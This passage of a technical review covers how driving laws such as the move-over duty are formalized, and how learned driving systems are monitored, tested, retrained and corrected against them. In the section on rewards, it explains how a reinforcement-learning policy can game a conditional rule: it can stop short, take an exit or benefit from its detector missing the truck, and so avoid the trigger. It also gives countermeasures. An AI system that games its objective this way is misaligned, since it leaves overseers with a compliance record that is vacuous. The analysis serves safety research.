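A message can establish that the trigger for a duty is present, but a car should not treat the lack of a message as evidence that the trigger is absent. Suppose 60% of stopped emergency vehicles broadcast, and the car's own detector finds 95% of them whether or not they broadcast. A car that responds to either source misses 2% of these vehicles, while a car that waits for both misses 43%. A car that responds to either source will also respond to all of the detector's false alarms, so it still needs a cautious response to unconfirmed alarms.

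Broadcasts would also help regulators check compliance afterwards. A regulator could use a log of when and where each emergency vehicle was transmitting to list encounters without relying on what the car detected. It could then check what the car did at each one, including those where the car's own record shows an empty shoulder.

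## Testing learned driving systems against formalized law

With a log of where fire trucks have stopped, a regulator can check how a car behaved at trucks it has already passed. A developer about to release new software needs to know how the car will behave at the next one. Engineers can compare a driving system with a formula in three ways:

| Method | What engineers examine | What a good result establishes |
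|---|---|---|
| Proof | Every behaviour that a mathematical model of the car and its surroundings allows | The system never violates the formula, provided the model is accurate |
| Monitoring | One drive, during or after it | That drive did not violate the formula |
| Testing | Many drives that engineers set up | The system did not violate the formula on those drives |

A proof for the move-over duty would have to cover every position of the fire truck and every arrangement of traffic around it. This is feasible for a small program whose inputs are positions and speeds, such as the lane-change detector that Rizaldi and colleagues checked in Isabelle. But many learned policies take in camera images, and a single colour image of 1,280 by 720 pixels contains about 2.8 million numbers. A greater obstacle is that nobody can define mathematically which images show a fire truck with its lights flashing,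 so there is no exact theorem to prove.

Testing on real roads is slow. *Scene Flow Specifications* (Woodlief, Toledo and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that automated cars would have to drive 11 billion miles to show that they are as safe as human drivers, measured by deaths. All the automated vehicles registered in California drove 9 million miles in 2023, and at that rate it would take about 1,200 years. At Waymo's two million miles a week, it would take about a century, and the software would change many times before then. For complete learned policies, researchers therefore rely mostly on monitoring and testing, usually in simulators.

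### Nine Virginia rules in a simulator

In 2024, Felipe Toledo and others at the University of Virginia presented a monitor based on scene graphs. They used CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and built each graph from the simulator's exact data. The driving agents had to rely on simulated sensors, so the monitor could register things the agents failed to detect. A monitor that used a car's own detector would miss whatever that detector missed.

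The group wrote nine properties based on Virginia's driving code in LTLf. Three of them contain a number that the code leaves open, and the group tried three values for each, which made 15 monitors. They then ran three learned agents, InterFuser, TCP and LAV, on ten routes each. These had been the top-ranked agents on CARLA's public leaderboard in June 2022. The table gives the number of routes, out of ten, on which each agent violated a property at least once:

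| Property | InterFuser | TCP | LAV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay out of the opposing lane | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Stay on the road | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Do not steer right in the rightmost lane | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Do not drive fast within 4 m of a vehicle ahead | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Do not accelerate on coming within 4 m of a vehicle ahead | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Do not stop without a reason | 9 | 6 | 2 |
| Do not occupy two lanes for more than 10 s | 5 | 3 | 6 |
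| Leave an intersection within 10 s | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| Stop at stop signs | 7 | 8 | 7 |

Over all 15 monitors, InterFuser had 72 violations out of a possible 150, LAV 65 and TCP 51.

Some of these are plain driving errors. *SD4AS* (Toledo, 2025), a doctoral dissertation on the wider project, shows InterFuser missing a bend and crossing into the opposing lane, and LAV turning left onto the median. The stop-sign result is also damning, because a car can satisfy the formula by stopping anywhere in the stretch of lane that the sign controls, even well before the line.

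Other figures reflect the formulas more than the driving. All three agents broke the steering rule on every route, and Esterle and colleagues had warned that a violation rate near 100% probably indicates an error in the formalization. The formula probably fails here because a driver in the rightmost lane has to steer right on every right-hand bend. Of the 17 violations of the rule against stopping without a reason, the group found nine unjustifiable. In four others, the agent had stopped for a vehicle further ahead than the 7 m in the formula, and in the remaining four, a traffic light was just changing from red.

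None of the nine properties concerns an emergency vehicle or a school bus.

### Keeping track of the same vehicle

The 2024 monitor could not check whether a proposition was true of the same vehicle at two moments. Virginia forbids following another vehicle too closely, and an engineer might define following as being too close for two samples in a row. Suppose a car is too close to a van at one sample, changes lanes, and is too close to a different vehicle at the next. The proposition "too close to some vehicle" is true both times, so the monitor reports a violation, although the driver followed neither vehicle.

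*Scene Flow Specifications* replaces "some vehicle" with a placeholder, *v*, and runs a separate copy of the monitor for each vehicle that *v* could stand for:

| Sample | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Too close to some vehicle | 1 | 1 |
| Too close to *v*, where *v* is the van | 1 | 0 |
| Too close to *v*, where *v* is the other car | 0 | 1 |

Neither copy has two 1s in a row, so there is no violation. Right of way at a stop sign needs the same treatment. A driver must wait for the vehicle that arrived first, and a monitor that doesn't track vehicles separately might require the driver to wait until the intersection is empty.

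The Virginia group sorted the sections of the state's driving code by this criterion. Of the 114 that apply to automated vehicles, the 2024 monitor could fully express 87. Expressing another 23 requires tracking. The remaining four are too imprecise to express, including the general ban on reckless driving and the section on aggressive driving that *NeuroSTAR* reduced to a single proposition.

The claim that a section can be expressed assumes that the software building the scene graph can supply relations such as "too close", and someone still has to decide how close that is. The group published formulas for eight of the 23 sections that need tracking. The move-over and school-bus sections are among the 87 that don't, but the paper gives no formula for either.

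Running a copy for every vehicle takes a lot of computation. Without optimization, one property with three placeholders would have required about 10^28,000 copies for the group's recordings. The optimized program needed about 10^8. When it checked all properties in parallel for violations by the car alone, it finished within half a second for 99.63% of frames. The slowest frame took 13.5 seconds, in which a car at 30 m/s would cover about 400 m.

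The group then monitored InterFuser, TCP and LAV again, over 30 runs in total. The agents failed 34 times to yield to a vehicle that had reached an intersection earlier (TCP 16 times, LAV 14 and InterFuser 4). They also turned into the wrong lane nine times and twice passed a bicycle at less than 7 m. The group had chosen the 7 m limit because no vehicle broke the realistic one, which is based on the statute's three feet.

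Some of the 34 failures may result from how the formula defines arrival, though the paper does not say whether any do. In a separate recorded scenario, the monitor reported three other vehicles for going out of turn, each time because a vehicle had stopped several metres behind the line and the formula did not count it as having arrived. The public leaderboard also did not score this kind of yielding, so the agents' developers had little reason to train for it.

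One of the eight formulas is for § 46.2-829, the duty to yield to an approaching emergency vehicle. Under the formula, a car that arrives at an intersection where there is already a vehicle with emergency lights must wait at the edge until that vehicle has left. The formula is much narrower than the statute, since it does not cover an ambulance coming up behind the car on an open road.

The group checked this formula on a recorded scenario in which the car reaches an intersection first and then lets an ambulance through, and reported no violation. But because the car arrived before the ambulance, the published trigger never became true for it, so its compliance appears to be vacuous, even though it drove well. In the same scenario, the monitor flagged the ambulance for failing to wait its turn, because the right-of-way formula has no exception for emergency vehicles. In the 30 runs with learned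 agents, the monitor found no violation of the emergency-vehicle rule, but the paper does not report how often the trigger became true.

### Building the trigger into the test

A test without a fire truck provides no evidence about the move-over duty. Saha, Woodlief and colleagues (2026), in *STADA*, therefore generate tests from the "if" part of a rule, its precondition. Their rules do not include the move-over duty, but their method can be followed on it. Suppose the precondition is that a fire truck with flashing lights stands on the right shoulder ahead, that another vehicle is in the left lane either beside the car or behind it, and that the car later draws level with the truck:

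*truck_ahead* ∧ (*beside* ∨ *behind*) ∧ F *level*

1. **Split every "or" into separate cases.** The left lane has a vehicle beside the car only, behind it only, or in both places, which gives three formulas.
2. **Draw each case as a graph.** The nodes are the car, the truck and the other vehicles, up to a number that the tester sets. Each edge has a relation and a time, such as "truck ahead of car, initially" or "truck level with car, eventually". The program discards contradictory graphs, for example those in which one vehicle is both ahead of and behind another, and removes duplicates.
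3. **Construct the opening scene.** Each initial edge becomes a constraint in Scenic, a programming language for describing scenes. "Near", for instance, becomes a distance of 10 to 16 m. A truck 300 m away would need a new relation with its own range.
4. **Choose routes.** The program picks a destination for each vehicle that fits the graph, finds several short routes to it and keeps those that differ most from one another.
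5. **Run the simulation.** The agent under test drives the car, and the program controls only its route. To bring the vehicles together, the program slows those ahead of the car and speeds up those behind it. The parked fire truck would have to be exempt from this.
6. **Check the trace.** A monitor determines whether the precondition occurred and, if it did, whether the agent did what the rule requires.

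Testers would need to choose routes for this duty with particular care. If the prescribed route runs through the left lane, an agent that cannot recognize a fire truck will pass the test just by following the route.

Saha and colleagues applied the method to eight rules from the Virginia code, with InterFuser and a newer learned agent, Transfuser++. One of the rules proved too strict to trigger, so they added a relaxed version of it. Together the preconditions can come about in 15 physically possible ways, which they call configurations. They compared 80 simulations from their method with up to 80 from each of three others:

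| Method | Configurations reached with InterFuser | With Transfuser++ |
|---|---|---|
| STADA | 12 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| Random placement, ten times as many vehicles | 5 | 5 |
| Random placement | 3 | 2 |
| Language model writes the scenes | 1 | 2 |

STADA overtook the best alternative after 10 to 12 simulations and matched its coverage with one-sixth as many simulations. The comparison with the language model is less informative, because it used a 2023 version of GPT-4 and only three of the eight programs the model wrote would run.

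Two of the preconditions involve emergency vehicles. In one, the car enters an intersection with traffic lights while a vehicle with emergency lights is there. Only STADA produced this situation, and it did so with both agents. In the other, the car approaches an emergency vehicle whose siren is on, and STADA reached three of the four possible configurations.

Neither agent could be made to overtake in the opposing lane. Their training had not included this manoeuvre, and they stayed behind the slower vehicle whatever route they received. A test may therefore never take place if its trigger depends on the agent's own behaviour. The fire truck is present whatever the agent does, although an agent that stops 100 m short of the truck would never draw level with it.

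These percentages measure coverage, not compliance. Coverage of 80% means that 12 of the 15 configurations occurred at least once, and an agent could have broken the rule in all of them. Saha and colleagues do not report how often the agents complied, and four simulations per graph would be too few to estimate a compliance rate. At 95% confidence, an agent that complies four times out of four could still have a failure rate of about 50%. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 tests without a failure, assuming that the tests are independent and resemble the encounters the agent will have on the road.

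### Searching for violations

In an older approach, *LawBreaker* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2022) expresses Chinese traffic laws in a language based on STL and searches directly for ways to make a driving system violate them.

The program first lists the ways to break a formula. G((*a* ∨ *b*) → *c*) can be broken in two ways, with either *a* or *b* holding at some moment when *c* does not. In the move-over law, *a* could be a fire truck with flashing lights, *b* a broken-down car with its hazard flashers on, and *c* the required conduct. The program looks for each violation separately because a system might respond to fire trucks but ignore broken-down cars.

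The method runs random scenes and uses robustness values to calculate how close each came to each violation. It then varies the closest scenes by changing positions, speeds, weather, time of day and vehicle types. For example, if the limit is 80 km/h, a drive that peaks at 78 is a better starting point than one that peaks at 60. The method works less well when a trigger is either true or false, such as whether a light is flashing. Scenes without a flashing light are all equally far from having one, so the search may find the trigger only by chance.

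Sun and colleagues tested Apollo, a self-driving system from the Chinese company Baidu that consists of separate modules rather than a single learned policy. Apollo's perception software was still under development, so the researchers gave the system the exact positions of all objects. Any violations were therefore failures of planning, not perception. The researchers examined 60 rules, could write 57 of them as formulas and could test 24 in their simulator. None of the 12 motorway rules could be tested there. Apollo violated 14 of the 24 testable rules, and 173 of the generated tests ended in accidents.

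Apollo broke the yellow-light formula in two tests, for opposite reasons. In one, it reached the stop line as the light turned yellow, hesitated, and then crossed on red. In the other, it had room to stop for a yellow light but rushed through and caused an accident.

Some of the formulas are stricter than the law. Chinese law allows vehicles to pass on green, but the published formula requires a car at the line to start moving within two time steps if nobody else has priority. A car that waits a little longer violates the formula without breaking the law. The program was also designed to find scenes in which Apollo breaks the law, so the results do not measure how often it does so in ordinary traffic.

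### Work zones and combined scores

*Safe2Drive* (Sahu, Panda and colleagues, 2026) tested two recent learned agents, LEAD and SimLingo, on 100 difficult routes in CARLA. Of these, 75 pass through road works, 10 involve pedestrians who run into the road, and 15 involve people hidden from view. The test uses scores instead of formulas. The standard driving score, from 0 to 100, combines progress along the route with penalties for collisions and other infractions.

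LEAD scored 94.7 on Bench2Drive and 40.0 on the new routes in Safe2Drive, which extends that benchmark. SimLingo's score fell from 85.1 to 41.0. In work zones, LEAD succeeded on 35% of routes and collided on 36%. SimLingo succeeded on 40% and collided on 45%. Both agents had trouble where barrels and cones redefine the lanes, and Waymo's cars failed a similar task on real freeways.

Sahu and colleagues also propose a stricter score, on which LEAD gets 11.9 and SimLingo 15.3. Most of the extra drop comes from a factor for smooth driving, not from law or collisions. The added safety penalties lower LEAD's score from 40.0 to 36.9, and the smoothness factor then lowers it to 11.9. A regulator who saw only the final score could not tell whether a car had lost points for hitting cones or for braking abruptly.

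In one example, a child runs across the road on a stormy night. The child appeared in SimLingo's camera view 0.65 seconds before the car hit the child at 36 km/h. A human driver with a reaction time of one second would not yet have touched the brake, so this case is weak evidence of poor judgement. The red-light violations are harder to excuse, because seven of the nine routes on which an agent ran a red light were in clear daylight.

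### Knowing a rule and driving by it

A driving system might break a rule because it has never learned the rule or because it fails to apply it. *DriveCombo* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests knowledge of the rules separately by asking language models that accept images what a driver should do. Its roughly 70,000 multiple-choice questions draw on the traffic rules of five countries and fall into five levels, from a single rule at the lowest to a conflict between rules at the highest.

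The best of 14 models, GPT-5 pro, correctly answered 86.9% of the single-rule questions but only 44.2% of the questions on conflicts. Random guessing among four options would give 25%. Replacing the images with a written description raised the score on conflicts to only 47.4%, so the difficulty is mostly in reasoning rather than vision. All 14 models date from 2025 or earlier, and current models may score much higher.

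The questions on conflicts are marked against a fixed ranking that puts pedestrians' lives first, making way for emergency vehicles second and an officer's directions third. Ma and colleagues cite Chinese law for this ranking. In Virginia, an officer's direction overrides the duty to pull over for an ambulance, so a model that applied Virginia law to a conflict between the two would be marked wrong.

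The ambulance also appears in an example that the researchers gave to the language model that wrote the questions. An ambulance approaches from behind in heavy traffic. Option A is to pull over and stop, and option B is to maintain speed and stay in lane. The explanation supports A, but the answer key marks B as correct. Three language models, including GPT-5 pro, checked every finished question, and all three had to approve it. GPT-5 pro therefore approved the answers to all the conflict questions when it could see them, but chose fewer than half of those answers when it could not. Human drivers scored above 98% on a sample, which suggests that most of the answers are sensible. That is surprisingly high for questions designed to be borderline, because borderline cases divided people in the Queensland overtaking study.

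Ma and colleagues tested whether knowing the rules improves driving by training two models on their questions and then having them plan routes through recorded traffic. For one model, the average distance between the planned path and the one the human driver took fell from 3.24 to 2.68 m. Training on an older set of questions about traffic rules had already reduced it to 2.91 m. But a path closer to a human driver's is not necessarily more lawful, since a model that perfectly copied a driver who ignored the move-over law would have an average distance of zero.

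Ma and colleagues also turned some of their scenes into 15 short driving tests. Two learned driving systems, UniAD and VAD, each completed two of them. Neither system answers questions, and the study did not test its question-answering models on these routes. It therefore shows that both tasks are hard, but does not measure the gap between performance on the questions and performance on the road.

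Researchers would have to give one model both tasks in the same scene to measure the gap. As the car approaches the fire truck, they could pause the simulation, ask what the law requires, and then let the model drive on. If it answers "change lanes" but stays in the right lane at 30 m/s, more training on legal questions is unlikely to help. If it gives the wrong answer but still moves over, it may just be avoiding an obstacle rather than following the law.

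A driverless car can recognize an emergency vehicle and still collide with it. In 2023 a car from Cruise, then General Motors' self-driving unit, collided with a fire truck that was on its way to an emergency. According to the company's account, quoted in *Scene Flow Specifications*, the car identified the truck almost immediately. But the truck had moved into the oncoming lane to get around a red light, and the car had difficulty predicting its path.

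### Which duties the tests cover

Together these studies include very few tests of conditional duties:

| Duty | Closest test | What the test lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Yield to an approaching emergency vehicle | Saha and colleagues create an encounter at an intersection; Ma and colleagues ask questions about it | A compliance rate, and encounters on an open road |
| Move over for a stopped emergency vehicle | None | A scenario in which the duty applies |
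| Stop for a school bus | Sahu and colleagues hide a child behind a stationary bus | Flashing lights, a stop arm and the duty to remain stopped |
| Stay out of an incident scene | Sahu and colleagues test work zones | Emergency crews, hoses and an officer's directions |
| Form an emergency corridor | None | A scenario in which the duty applies |

Sahu and colleagues plan to add encounters with emergency vehicles and school buses with extended stop arms. The closest thing to a result on whether driving systems yield still comes from the Chinese competition that Jian and colleagues monitored, but it has no separate figure for emergency vehicles.

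A useful move-over test would need three versions of each scene: with the truck's lights flashing, with its lights off and with no truck. An agent that moves left in all three may be biased toward the left lane. If it moves left only when the truck is there, whether or not the lights are flashing, it has probably learned to keep away from large parked vehicles. That agent would pass a test that used only the flashing-lights version, but it might then drive at full speed past a police motorcycle on the shoulder, which triggers the same duty.

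## Making a learned driving system comply

Suppose tests show that a learned policy passes the fire truck in the right lane at 30 m/s. Its developer can train the policy further or add a program that corrects its decisions. Training might teach the policy to handle the whole approach well, but nobody can read the new parameters and confirm that it will do so in every scene. The program applies a rule that engineers can read, but it has to detect the fire truck itself and may act too late for a lane change.

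### Turning a formula into a loss

Imitation learning minimizes a loss that measures how far the policy departs from recorded driving. To teach a rule as well, developers add a second loss that is zero when the policy complies and grows with the size of the violation. This loss must be differentiable so that training can calculate how a small change in each parameter would affect it. *Property-Driven Training*, a guide to the Vehicle specification language for neural networks, calls translations from formulas to losses "differentiable logics".

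Toledo, Woodlief and colleagues (2025), in *T4PC*, applied this to driving. Each of their rules has a precondition, which a program checks on a scene graph, and a postcondition, which limits the network's output. The output for acceleration runs from −1 (hardest braking) to 1. One rule requires it to be at most −0.25 when the car's traffic light is red or yellow. If the network outputs 0.35 at a red light, the rule's loss is 0.60, the distance to the nearest permitted value. If the light is green, or the network already outputs −0.4, the loss is zero. The total is

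L = L_imitation + Σ λ_i L_i

where L_i is the loss for rule *i* and λ_i its weight. Each weight starts at zero. After every pass through the data it rises in proportion to the total loss for that rule, so a rule that the network keeps breaking gains influence.

When the recorded driver broke a rule, T4PC sets the imitation loss for that moment to zero and keeps only the rule's loss. This would help with move-over laws, because recordings of drivers who ignored them could stay in the data set without teaching the network to stay in the right lane.

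The method can't use the move-over formula directly. In the dissertation on the wider project, Toledo explains that each rule must give a single permitted range for the output at a single moment. This excludes "change lanes or slow down" and any rule containing "until". An engineer could split the duty into two rules, one that requires steering left when the left lane is clear and one that requires braking when that lane is blocked and the car is going faster than 20 m/s. This would also restore Virginia's preference for changing lanes, which the formula with "or" lost.

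Losing "until" causes a more serious problem. For stop signs, the group used one rule that requires full braking if the car is moving within 10 m of the sign, and another that requires acceleration if the car is standing there with nothing close ahead. Neither rule depends on whether the car has already stopped. As written, the first rule applies again as soon as the car starts to move, so a car that obeyed both exactly would repeatedly start and brake on its way to the line.

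### Why a rare trigger teaches almost nothing

When a conditional rule's trigger is absent, the rule's loss is zero, and so is its gradient, which determines how training changes the network's parameters. Suppose one recorded moment in 10,000 contains a stopped emergency vehicle and the network trains on batches of 256 moments. About 97.5% of the batches will contain no such vehicle, and the network will learn nothing about the duty from them. Raising the rule's weight does not help with those batches, and it makes the few others change the parameters sharply.

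Developers therefore have to add triggering cases. If *n* of *N* moments contain the trigger and the desired share is δ, they need (δ*N* − *n*)/(1 − δ) more triggering cases. With 100 cases in a million moments and a target of 10%, they need 111,000 new cases, or 1,110 variants of each original. A network trained on these variants might memorize the 100 original scenes without learning to recognize fire trucks in general.

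For stop signs, Toledo and colleagues found that only 0.44% of their 206,268 training moments met the precondition of the braking rule, and 0.23% met that of the rule for starting again. They copied moments that failed only the speed condition and changed the speed in the copies, which raised the shares to 10.75% and 5.62%. The images stayed the same, so the copies added no new stop signs. If the data contained no fire trucks, a developer would have to simulate the scene or draw a truck into existing images, and the network might then learn to recognize drawn trucks rather than real ones.

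Collecting more ordinary driving data is an inefficient remedy. Toledo compared public data sets by counting distinct arrangements of vehicles and lanes. A highway set with 522,434 images had only about three times as many arrangements as an urban set with 16,095, although the highway set's lower image resolution probably hid some of the variety. A simulated data set contained none of the 24 possible arrangements in which a vehicle is very close ahead and the lane to the left is empty. A car approaching a fire truck that juts into its lane would face much the same arrangement. Two of the four simulated towns had no left lane, and the simulator's cautious driver rarely got that close to anything.

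### What training for rules achieved

In a controlled experiment, Toledo and colleagues trained networks on simulated driving in five towns and tested them on images from a sixth, using each town as the test in turn. These are the total violations:

| Rule | Ordinary training | Trained on this rule alone | Trained on six rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop for anything within 10 m ahead in the lane | 522 | 192 | 423 |
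| Stop for a red or yellow light | 4,198 | 854 | 1,118 |
| Accelerate if nothing requires stopping | 2,293 | 1,511 | 1,781 |
| Accelerate at a green light if the way is clear | 588 | 190 | 471 |
| Do not steer right in the rightmost lane | 5,912 | 0 | 0 |

Ordinary training already produced no violations of the sixth rule, against steering left in the leftmost lane.

The rules conflict because some call for braking and others for acceleration. Training on only the first rule, which prevents collisions, removed 63% of its violations, but training on all six rules removed only 19%. A traffic code has far more than six rules.

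The network learned to obey the steering rule without exception. This is a concern because the rule limits steering to about 5 degrees, even on right-hand bends, where drivers must steer right. The experiment only compared outputs with images, so it does not show how such a network would take a sharp bend.

The group then fine-tuned two complete driving systems, TCP and InterFuser, and drove them on ten simulated routes. The two stop-sign rules reduced TCP's stop-sign infractions by 38% on average. InterFuser's average score for red-light infractions fell from 0.42 to 0.19 after the longest training, but its score for running out of time rose from 0.14 to 0.23. InterFuser contains a hand-written controller of more than 400 lines, and gradients can't pass through ordinary code, so the group had to train a second network to imitate the controller before it could apply the method.

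### Rewards that teach a policy to avoid the trigger

Reinforcement learning can handle duties that span time. The policy drives in a simulator and receives a numerical reward for its actions, and training adjusts the policy to increase its total reward. Toledo and colleagues cite research going back to 2017 that derives such rewards from temporal formulas. A reward can depend on a whole drive, so a developer could use the full move-over formula, including "until".

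Using a conditional formula as a reward is difficult because a car can satisfy it either by doing what it requires or by keeping its "if" part false. For example, a simplified rule might require the car to be in the left lane whenever the truck is less than 300 m ahead. If the rule's robustness value is the reward, the car scores either the distance to the truck minus 300 m or its margin inside the left lane, whichever is larger. Passing the truck with a margin of 0.5 m inside the left lane scores 0.5, but stopping in the road 310 m short of the truck scores 10, so training on this reward would teach the policy to stop and block the motorway instead of passing.

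A plain penalty for violations avoids that absurdity, but the policy can still learn to avoid situations where the duty applies. Suppose it loses 50 points for passing the truck unlawfully, 3 for the time lost in passing lawfully, and 25 for leaving the motorway at an earlier exit. Early in training, the policy complies in only 20% of encounters, so staying on the motorway loses it 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 3 = 40.6 points on average. The exit is better until the policy complies in about 53% of encounters, but a policy that always takes the exit gets no practice at complying. It may therefore never learn to pass lawfully, although doing so would lose it far fewer points.

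Leaving the motorway before a fire truck arrives breaks no law, and a driver who hears about an accident may sensibly do it. But the policy has not learned the duty, and one day it will encounter a truck when there is no exit to take. Until then its record will look perfect because its compliance is vacuous, meaning that the duty is never triggered.

The incentive is worse if the reward depends on the car's own detector. The policy then also gains when the detector misses the truck, for instance because the car is following a lorry so closely that it blocks the camera's view. Developers can prevent this by computing the reward from the simulator's exact data. They can prevent detours by starting training drives beyond the last exit, and check that the trained policy still meets as many fire trucks on the same routes as it did before. A bonus for each lawful pass would be a poor substitute,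 because the policy might learn to turn round and pass the truck again.

### Repairing the plan

A driving system can be corrected during the drive without changing its policy. *REDriver* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that sits between the planner and the controls of Baidu's Apollo. The program checks each planned trajectory against an STL formula and repairs the trajectory if its robustness falls below a threshold.

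Suppose the car in the example has slowed to 26 m/s in the right lane, with lorries in the left lane and the fire truck now 96 m ahead. The planner intends to reach the truck in four seconds at 22 m/s. The rule is that, when level with the truck, the car must be in the left lane or travelling at 20 m/s or less. With a threshold of 0.5, the repair works like this:

1. **Build a trace from the plan.** At second 4 the car is level with the truck, at 22 m/s and 3 m short of the left lane.
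2. **Calculate robustness.** Speed scores 20 − 22 = −2 and lane position −3. "Or" takes the higher, −2, which is below 0.5.
3. **Find the earliest moment at fault.** The rule requires nothing before the car is level with the truck, so this is second 4.
4. **Calculate the gradient.** Each 1 m/s of extra speed lowers the score by 1. Lane position has almost no effect, because it is not the higher of the two values.
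5. **Change the variable with the largest effect.** The change is (0.5 − (−2)) / (−1) = −2.5, so the planned speed at second 4 becomes 19.5 m/s. If a change lowers the robustness, the program keeps halving it until the robustness rises.

The controls now have to slow the car from 23 to 19.5 m/s in the last second, which is firm but feasible braking.

If the plan were slightly faster, at 24 m/s, speed would score −4 and lane position −3, so lane position would have nearly all the effect. The program would then move the planned position 3.5 m to the left, among the lorries. The formula therefore also needs a rule against collisions. Even with that rule, the choice of repair depends on how someone has weighted metres against metres per second.

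Sun and colleagues tested the program on scenarios that they had selected because Apollo broke Chinese traffic law in them. For the traffic-light rules, these are the numbers of runs, out of 100, that satisfied the formula:

| Scenario | Apollo alone | Best threshold | Threshold of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double-lined junction | 40 | 99 | 80 |
| Single-direction junction | 18 | 96 | 35 |
| T-junction | 45 | 55 | 43 |

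The check took less than 2.5 milliseconds on average. At the T-junction, where traffic was heavy, Apollo sometimes issued a stop command, which takes priority over the planned trajectory, so some of the repairs had no effect. A threshold of 1.0 made the program intervene too often. At the single-direction junction, it altered about 43% of all plans, compared with 4% at a threshold of 0.9.

In the first two scenarios, Apollo failed mainly because it hesitated at green lights, and the repair made it drive on. Part of the gain is therefore better compliance with a green-light formula that is stricter than Chinese law. The best thresholds also come from the same scenarios used to measure the results, which biases those results in the method's favour.

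Sun and colleagues prove that each repair increases the plan's robustness in a smoothed version of the calculation, but a repaired plan can still violate the rule. The proof also applies only to the plan, and the drive will match the plan only if the sensor data are accurate, which the researchers assume, and other road users move as predicted.

*μDrive* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024), by some of the same researchers, intervenes a step earlier. It lets a user write rules with a trigger, conditions, an action and an exit trigger, which correspond closely to the parts of a conditional duty. While a rule is active, it changes a setting of Apollo's planner, such as the maximum speed. The planner then computes a complete trajectory under the new setting, which avoids altering a single point that then doesn't fit the rest. A developer could write the slow-down part of the move-over duty this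 way, after adding an event for a stopped emergency vehicle.

### Correcting the output of a learned policy

A policy that turns camera images directly into steering and braking may not produce a separate plan that could be corrected. Toledo, Woodlief and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Autonomous Vehicle Behavior to Ensure Rule Compliance*, therefore correct the final commands. Their program, M4PC, needs only the sensor data that the driving system receives and the commands it produces. It builds its own scene graph, finds the rules whose preconditions hold, and works out which commands satisfy all of them. If the system's command does not, M4PC replaces it with the nearest one that does. At a red light, it would change full acceleration (1) to light braking (−0.25).

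The group tested M4PC on TCP, InterFuser and Pylot, a system made of separate modules that T4PC could not retrain. One version used exact scene graphs from the simulator. The other used UniAD, a neural network that detects objects and lanes in camera images. The table gives average infraction scores, where lower is better:

| System and infraction | Original | T4PC | M4PC, exact graph | M4PC, camera images |
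|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP, stop signs | 1.10 | 0.94 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| InterFuser, red lights | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| Pylot, red lights | 0.54 | – | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Pylot, stop signs | 0.44 | – | 0.00 | 0.24 |

M4PC clearly outperformed training when it was given the trigger. When it had to detect the trigger from images, it still worked well for stop signs but hardly changed how often the systems ran red lights. Toledo and colleagues attribute the red-light result for Pylot to UniAD's difficulty with distant traffic lights. A fire truck's lamps are even harder to detect, since the software has to establish that they are flashing.

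The comparison with T4PC is rough, because the group picked one of five trained networks at random for each system. M4PC also had side effects. With camera images, TCP's score for hitting other vehicles rose from 0.10 to 0.22, though these scores vary a lot between runs. With exact graphs, InterFuser was blocked more often (0.26, up from zero). The original system had sometimes kept going by pushing slowly into whatever was in front of it, which M4PC prevented. Getting unstuck then requires a new route, which M4PC can't plan.

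M4PC guarantees that the corrected command satisfies the postcondition of every rule it has found to be active, but a postcondition may be too weak to achieve the rule's purpose. For example, the rule "stop for anything within 10 m ahead" only requires a braking command of −0.25. If full braking is 8 m/s² and −0.25 produces a quarter of that, a car at 10 m/s needs 25 m to stop, so it can satisfy the rule and still hit the obstacle.

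The program also evaluates only the present moment, so it can slow a car beside a fire truck but can't prepare a lane change 150 m in advance. UniAD is too slow to run at the rate a real car would need. The group saw some benefit from one check per second, but a car at 30 m/s covers 30 m between checks.

### Limiting the choice beforehand

A program can also remove unlawful actions before the policy chooses. The duties of ships are a good example. When two power-driven vessels are on crossing courses with a risk of collision, the international collision regulations require the one that has the other on its starboard (right) side to keep out of the way. The other must normally hold its course and speed. Both duties begin with the encounter. The regulations also state when an overtaking ship's duty ends, which Virginia's move-over law only implies for drivers. The ship must keep clear until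 it is "finally past and clear".

Krasowski and Althoff (2024) apply reinforcement learning with hard limits to these rules in *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea*. In general, such a system checks the available actions at every step and lets the policy choose only from those it can verify as compliant. If a ship must give way, for example, the policy cannot choose to hold its course into the other ship's path. A penalty would only lower the reward for that action, and a learning policy would have to try it to find that out. With a hard limit, the policy need never break the rule, even during training.

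Any such proof holds only for the formula, the model of how the ship moves and the assumed behaviour of the other vessel. It does not prove that the formula captures the regulations or that the radar has detected every ship. A hard limit also doesn't prevent trigger avoidance. Sailing a long way round to avoid all encounters is lawful, so the limit permits it and the reward still has to discourage it.

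*SanDRA* applies a filter of this kind to a large language model. The model receives a description of the traffic and ranks a few pairs of actions, such as "decelerate, follow lane". The program turns each pair into a formula, combines it with the formalized traffic rules, and calculates the *reachable set*, which is all the states the car could get to while satisfying both and avoiding every area another vehicle might occupy. If the set becomes empty within the planning period, no manoeuvre meets these conditions, and the program tries the next pair. If every pair fails, the car follows a fail-safe plan calculated in parallel.

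In one test, a car approached a junction at 7.7 m/s and the researchers instructed the model to "drive faster". The model's first choice was to accelerate into the right lane, but a vehicle ahead left the reachable set for that maneuver empty after 2.4 seconds. Its second choice, moving right at constant speed, also failed. Its third choice, slowing down in lane, was safe but unlawful, because the car was going too fast to restore the legal following distance without braking sharply, and another rule forbids sharp braking without a reason. The program rejected all three and stopped the car.

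*SanDRA* checks for collisions against every movement that other road users could make under the assumed traffic rules and physical limits, but it checks the car's own compliance with traffic rules against only their most likely paths. The fail-safe plan therefore prevents collisions as long as others stay within those assumptions, but a manoeuvre that passed the legal check can become unlawful if another driver does something unusual. Neither check accounts for a vehicle that the sensors have missed.

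The calculation also overestimates what the car can do, by design, because the exact set is generally infeasible to compute. An action is therefore impossible if the set is empty, but if it isn't, a planner still has to look for an actual trajectory inside it, and there may not be one.

On 800 recorded urban scenes, at least one of the model's three suggestions was safe in 99.8% of cases on average. The test left out the traffic rules because many of the recorded human drivers had broken them, so it provides little evidence about lawful driving. It also used the recorded paths of other vehicles as its predictions.

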